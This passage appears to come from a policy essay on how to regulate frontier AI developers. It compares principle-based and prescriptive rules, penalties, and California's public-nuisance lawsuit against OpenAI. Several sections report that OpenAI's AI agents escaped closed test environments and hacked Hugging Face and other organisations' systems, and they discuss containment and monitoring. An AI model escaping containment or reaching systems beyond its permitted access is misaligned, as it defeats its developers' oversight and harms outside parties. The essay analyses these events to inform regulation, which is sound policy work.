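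A rule can reduce risk even if the company dislikes it. Some safety measures would save a company money, but its managers never find them because looking takes time and the expected saving is small. A law that forces them to look removes this obstacle. Other measures cost the company more than it gains, even if they greatly benefit the public. Coglianese and Lazer accept that the government may have to compel companies to adopt those.

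Coglianese and Crum apply this reasoning to AI, stressing how much AI systems differ, with examples from self-driving cars, social media and software that sorts job applicants. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road at night. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify what she was. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night, whereas a regulator writing a fixed rule would have had to think of that problem in advance.

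Frontier developers fit this argument less well than AI in general does. Their models have many uses, but only a handful of companies train them, on similar chips and with similar methods. The technology changes quickly, but tests of what a model can do go out of date much faster than controls on who can copy its weights. Officials can't measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but they could easily count how often an AI agent reached the internet from a closed test environment. Coglianese and Lazer's own reasoning would therefore support a management-based duty for capability tests, a prescriptive one for staff logins and perhaps an outcome-based one for escapes from test environments.

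### How specific, and who decides?

Schuett and colleagues reach a similar position with a test that applies to one requirement at a time. Four questions set the most detail that a requirement should have:

- How well do experts understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- Do the companies' interests match the public's?

If companies' interests differ sharply from the public's, the law should either specify what companies must do or set a looser duty and have officials watch closely how companies interpret it.

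Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the detail also depends on how much each body knows, how often the requirement will need updating and how hard that is, whose interests each body serves, and whether someone above it can supervise its work.

One possible rule would require developers to disconnect every test of hacking ability from the internet. Experts understand the risk fairly well, because investigators now know in some detail how OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. Disconnection clearly helps, even if services such as logging need exceptions. The companies' interests differ from the public's, because isolation slows research and outsiders bear part of the damage from an escape. These three points favour a specific rule. The legislature could impose the duty itself and let DIGIT maintain the list of permitted connections, which will need to change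 more often than a statute can.

A rule that defined when a model becomes too dangerous in biology would fail the same test. The experts who rated Mythos 5.1's help with chemistry disagreed widely, and biology is no easier to judge.

Schuett and colleagues applied their questions to nine practices that the British government had listed in 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should fill in the detail |
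|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's abilities | Abstract | Companies, with regulators overseeing them |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract | Companies |
| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including model weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws in models | Regulators and standards bodies, with companies' help on model flaws |
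| Labels for AI-generated material | Rather specific | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Government may name priorities; researchers choose methods |
| Preventing misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies may set goals; companies choose methods |
| Checks on training data | Quite abstract | Standards bodies may recommend methods |

Schuett and colleagues call their framework a coarse tool and are unsure about many of the exact positions, but their table is still useful for judging the state laws. The laws are as loose on evaluations as the table recommends. Although Schuett and colleagues argue for starting with principles, they recommend firmer rules on security than the state laws, which only require a developer to describe its protections.

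### What has changed since 2024

The recommendation to start with broad principles rested on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong.

They assumed that the risks were poorly understood and that many safety practices were still new. Both remain true of biological weapons and of tests for hidden abilities. They are much less true of containment, now that two companies have documented how their models got into other organisations' systems and OpenAI has built tools to stop its own jobs. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" behind SB 53, in which acting early can entrench bad policies but waiting leaves people exposed. They see the law partly as a way to collect evidence for later rules. A good deal of that evidence is already available for containment, though it came mostly from voluntary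 disclosures and outside researchers rather than SB 53's reporting channel.

OpenAI's halt system supports the assumption that developers are best placed to invent new safety measures. But a legal minimum doesn't stop a company from inventing something better, particularly if the rule allows equally strong alternatives, as Part 500 does for multi-factor login.

The evidence on companies' incentives is mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, partly because of what competitors might do, which fits the assumption that market pressure and the public interest conflict. But OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, though no known law required it to withhold the model. Companies can act responsibly without detailed rules, but outsiders can't count on them to keep doing so.

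Schuett and colleagues also assumed that regulators have little expertise and are better at judging companies' practices than at writing rules. Regulators still have little expertise, but their relative strength in judging practices matters less than it did, because the state laws give hardly anyone the job of judging whether those practices are good enough. The 2024 paper paired its broad principles with close supervision, and even suggested basing some regulators permanently in developers' offices. California and New York adopted the flexibility without most of the supervision.

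The remaining assumption, that frontier developers can handle legal uncertainty, looks increasingly plausible. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026.

### What happened when states made factories plan

The best-known test of a planning rule comes from American factories. By the early 1990s, a number of states required plants that used toxic chemicals to study their use and write plans for reducing it. In Massachusetts, a state-authorised planner had to certify each plan, but the plant did not have to carry it out and the public could not read it.

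Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and the planning laws of 14 states. She compared changes at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not, which removes any nationwide trend. For instance, if releases fell by 40% in the planning states and 25% elsewhere, only the 15-point difference could be an effect of the laws.

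Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Later reviews put the extra reduction at roughly 30% and report that it had faded after about six years. It may have faded because plants ran out of the cheap improvements that planning had uncovered.

Other studies of pollution prevention also find reductions, though they measure slightly different things. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that state programmes, which included both voluntary schemes and compulsory plans, lowered the average plant's releases by 11% to 15% a year. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* found that the average project cut releases of the chemical it targeted by 9% to 16% in its first year. Changing raw materials worked well, while better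 inventory control had no detectable effect. A company with a genuine plan can therefore still fail to cut releases if it picks the wrong measure.

Evidence from food safety rules provides some further support. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study that found fewer foodborne illnesses after the US required juice producers to plan for hazards.

These results count against the claim that planning rules produce only paperwork. They also suggest that the benefit may fade unless somebody raises the standard. But they apply only partly to frontier AI. A developer gains from keeping thieves away from its weights and agents out of its servers, so if it were required to plan, it might well find improvements there that it would be glad to make. It gains much less from delaying a profitable model to protect strangers, and a plan alone is unlikely to change that.

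It will also be harder to find out whether the AI laws work. Plants reported their releases in pounds, and catastrophic risk has no such unit. Bennear could compare states with and without a law, but the same few developers offer the same models everywhere. California's rules therefore affect what people in Texas use too, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

Counting incident reports would not solve the problem. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that better monitoring could raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can check the figures. If DIGIT receives twice as many reports in 2028 as in 2027, developers may have become more careless or more honest. Test events planted to check a developer's monitoring would give a better measure, because the supervisor would know how many there were to find.

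### What breaking the rules costs

A fine deters a company that cares only about profit when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, where *G* is the gain from breaking the rule, *F* is the fine and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. In the earlier example, a developer gains $50 million by skipping two weeks of tests. If it has an even chance of having to pay, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter it.

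The next table compares the maximum penalties with annual revenue of $50 billion.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | About 11 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), repeat violation lasting 30 days | $90 million | 0.18% | About 16 hours |
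| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |

New York's maximum fine would not deter the company in the example even if it were certain to pay. The EU's would, if the company saw more than about a 3% chance of paying it in full. A fine set as a percentage also rises as a company grows, whereas the New York legislature would have to keep raising a fixed sum.

Real companies care about more than fines. A finding that a developer had lied about its safety tests would alarm customers, investors and staff, and might bring lawsuits worth far more than $3 million. Even a small penalty therefore has some deterrent effect, but only if somebody discovers the violation and makes it public.

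In New York that job falls to the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which Attorney General Letitia James announced on 17 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), it will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead the unit, which was still hiring.

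DIGIT receives developers' reports and the Attorney General brings most of the cases, whereas DFS does both jobs under Part 500. A separate team of prosecutors is less likely to grow friendly with the companies it investigates. But it will depend on DIGIT to notice suspicious reports and pass them on, and DIGIT has few staff to read them.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's AI law, SB 53, did not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack, and state officials had concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company anyway on 16 November 2026, relying on two much older and broader kinds of law.

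Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests of powerful models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint says this created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the flawed environment in which OpenAI chose to test. No court has ruled on these allegations.

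OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. Pusateri also said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

A public nuisance is, roughly, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a community or a considerable number of people. The concept is very useful here because it can cover technologies that lawmakers didn't foresee, but its breadth also gives a defendant plenty to dispute. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed a few companies and not the public. The state would presumably answer that the danger was much wider than the damage, and that the danger continues.

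Cases like this can also take many years. Santa Clara County sued several lead paint makers in 2000, and other Californian cities and counties later joined the case, which proceeded as a public nuisance claim. In 2019, the companies agreed to pay $305 million. If the case against OpenAI took even a quarter as long, developers would replace several generations of models before it ended.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a company that breaks another law in the course of business usually breaks this one too. A detailed duty to isolate hacking tests would have made Bonta's job much simpler, because the state could have pointed to the open connection and the rule against it. Without such a duty, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's conduct was a nuisance or was unfair, and lawyers can argue about either for years.

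Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents the state alleges counts as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which OpenAI earns in about two minutes. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2020 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after counting about 275,000 violations at $1,250 each. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million. Nobody yet knows what a court would count as one violation when many agents take part in a single attack.

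The requested court order could matter more than the money. Engadget reports that the order would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the state wins, a judge will have to decide what counts as secure, and may need to write requirements as detailed as any regulation. Those requirements would bind only one company, come after the harm, and be written by a general court with no particular knowledge of AI. So the state may still have to write the details that SB 53 left out.

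### A federal duty of care

In September 2026 US senators were drafting a bill that would give frontier developers a duty of care. It would require them to design their products to minimise catastrophic risks and to submit to federal assessments.

A duty of care is a principle in Schuett and colleagues' sense, because it requires reasonable precautions without listing them. American judges often explain what is reasonable with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A company is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

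*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose better isolation for a test would cost $20 million and an escape would cause $5 billion in harm. If the chance of an escape is 1%, the expected loss is $50 million, so the company should pay for the isolation. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $5 million and the company may reasonably skip it. Experts can easily disagree by a factor of ten about the probability for a frontier model, so two honest judges could reach opposite results. The proposed federal assessments might narrow that disagreement before a release instead of after an accident.

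A duty of care has one advantage over a rule that only makes companies follow their own frameworks, because an industry can't lower the standard by agreeing to do little. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges that sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied them, but the court reasoned that an entire industry could fall short of reasonable care. A frontier developer could likewise be liable for leaving out a cheap safeguard that none of its competitors used.

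Specific rules would still help a court apply the duty. In many American states, breaking a safety rule counts as carelessness, or at least as evidence of it, if the rule exists to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Obeying the rule usually doesn't prove that a company was careful enough. A developer that disconnected its tests, as a rule required, could still lose a case if it ignored an alert that its agents were getting out by another route.
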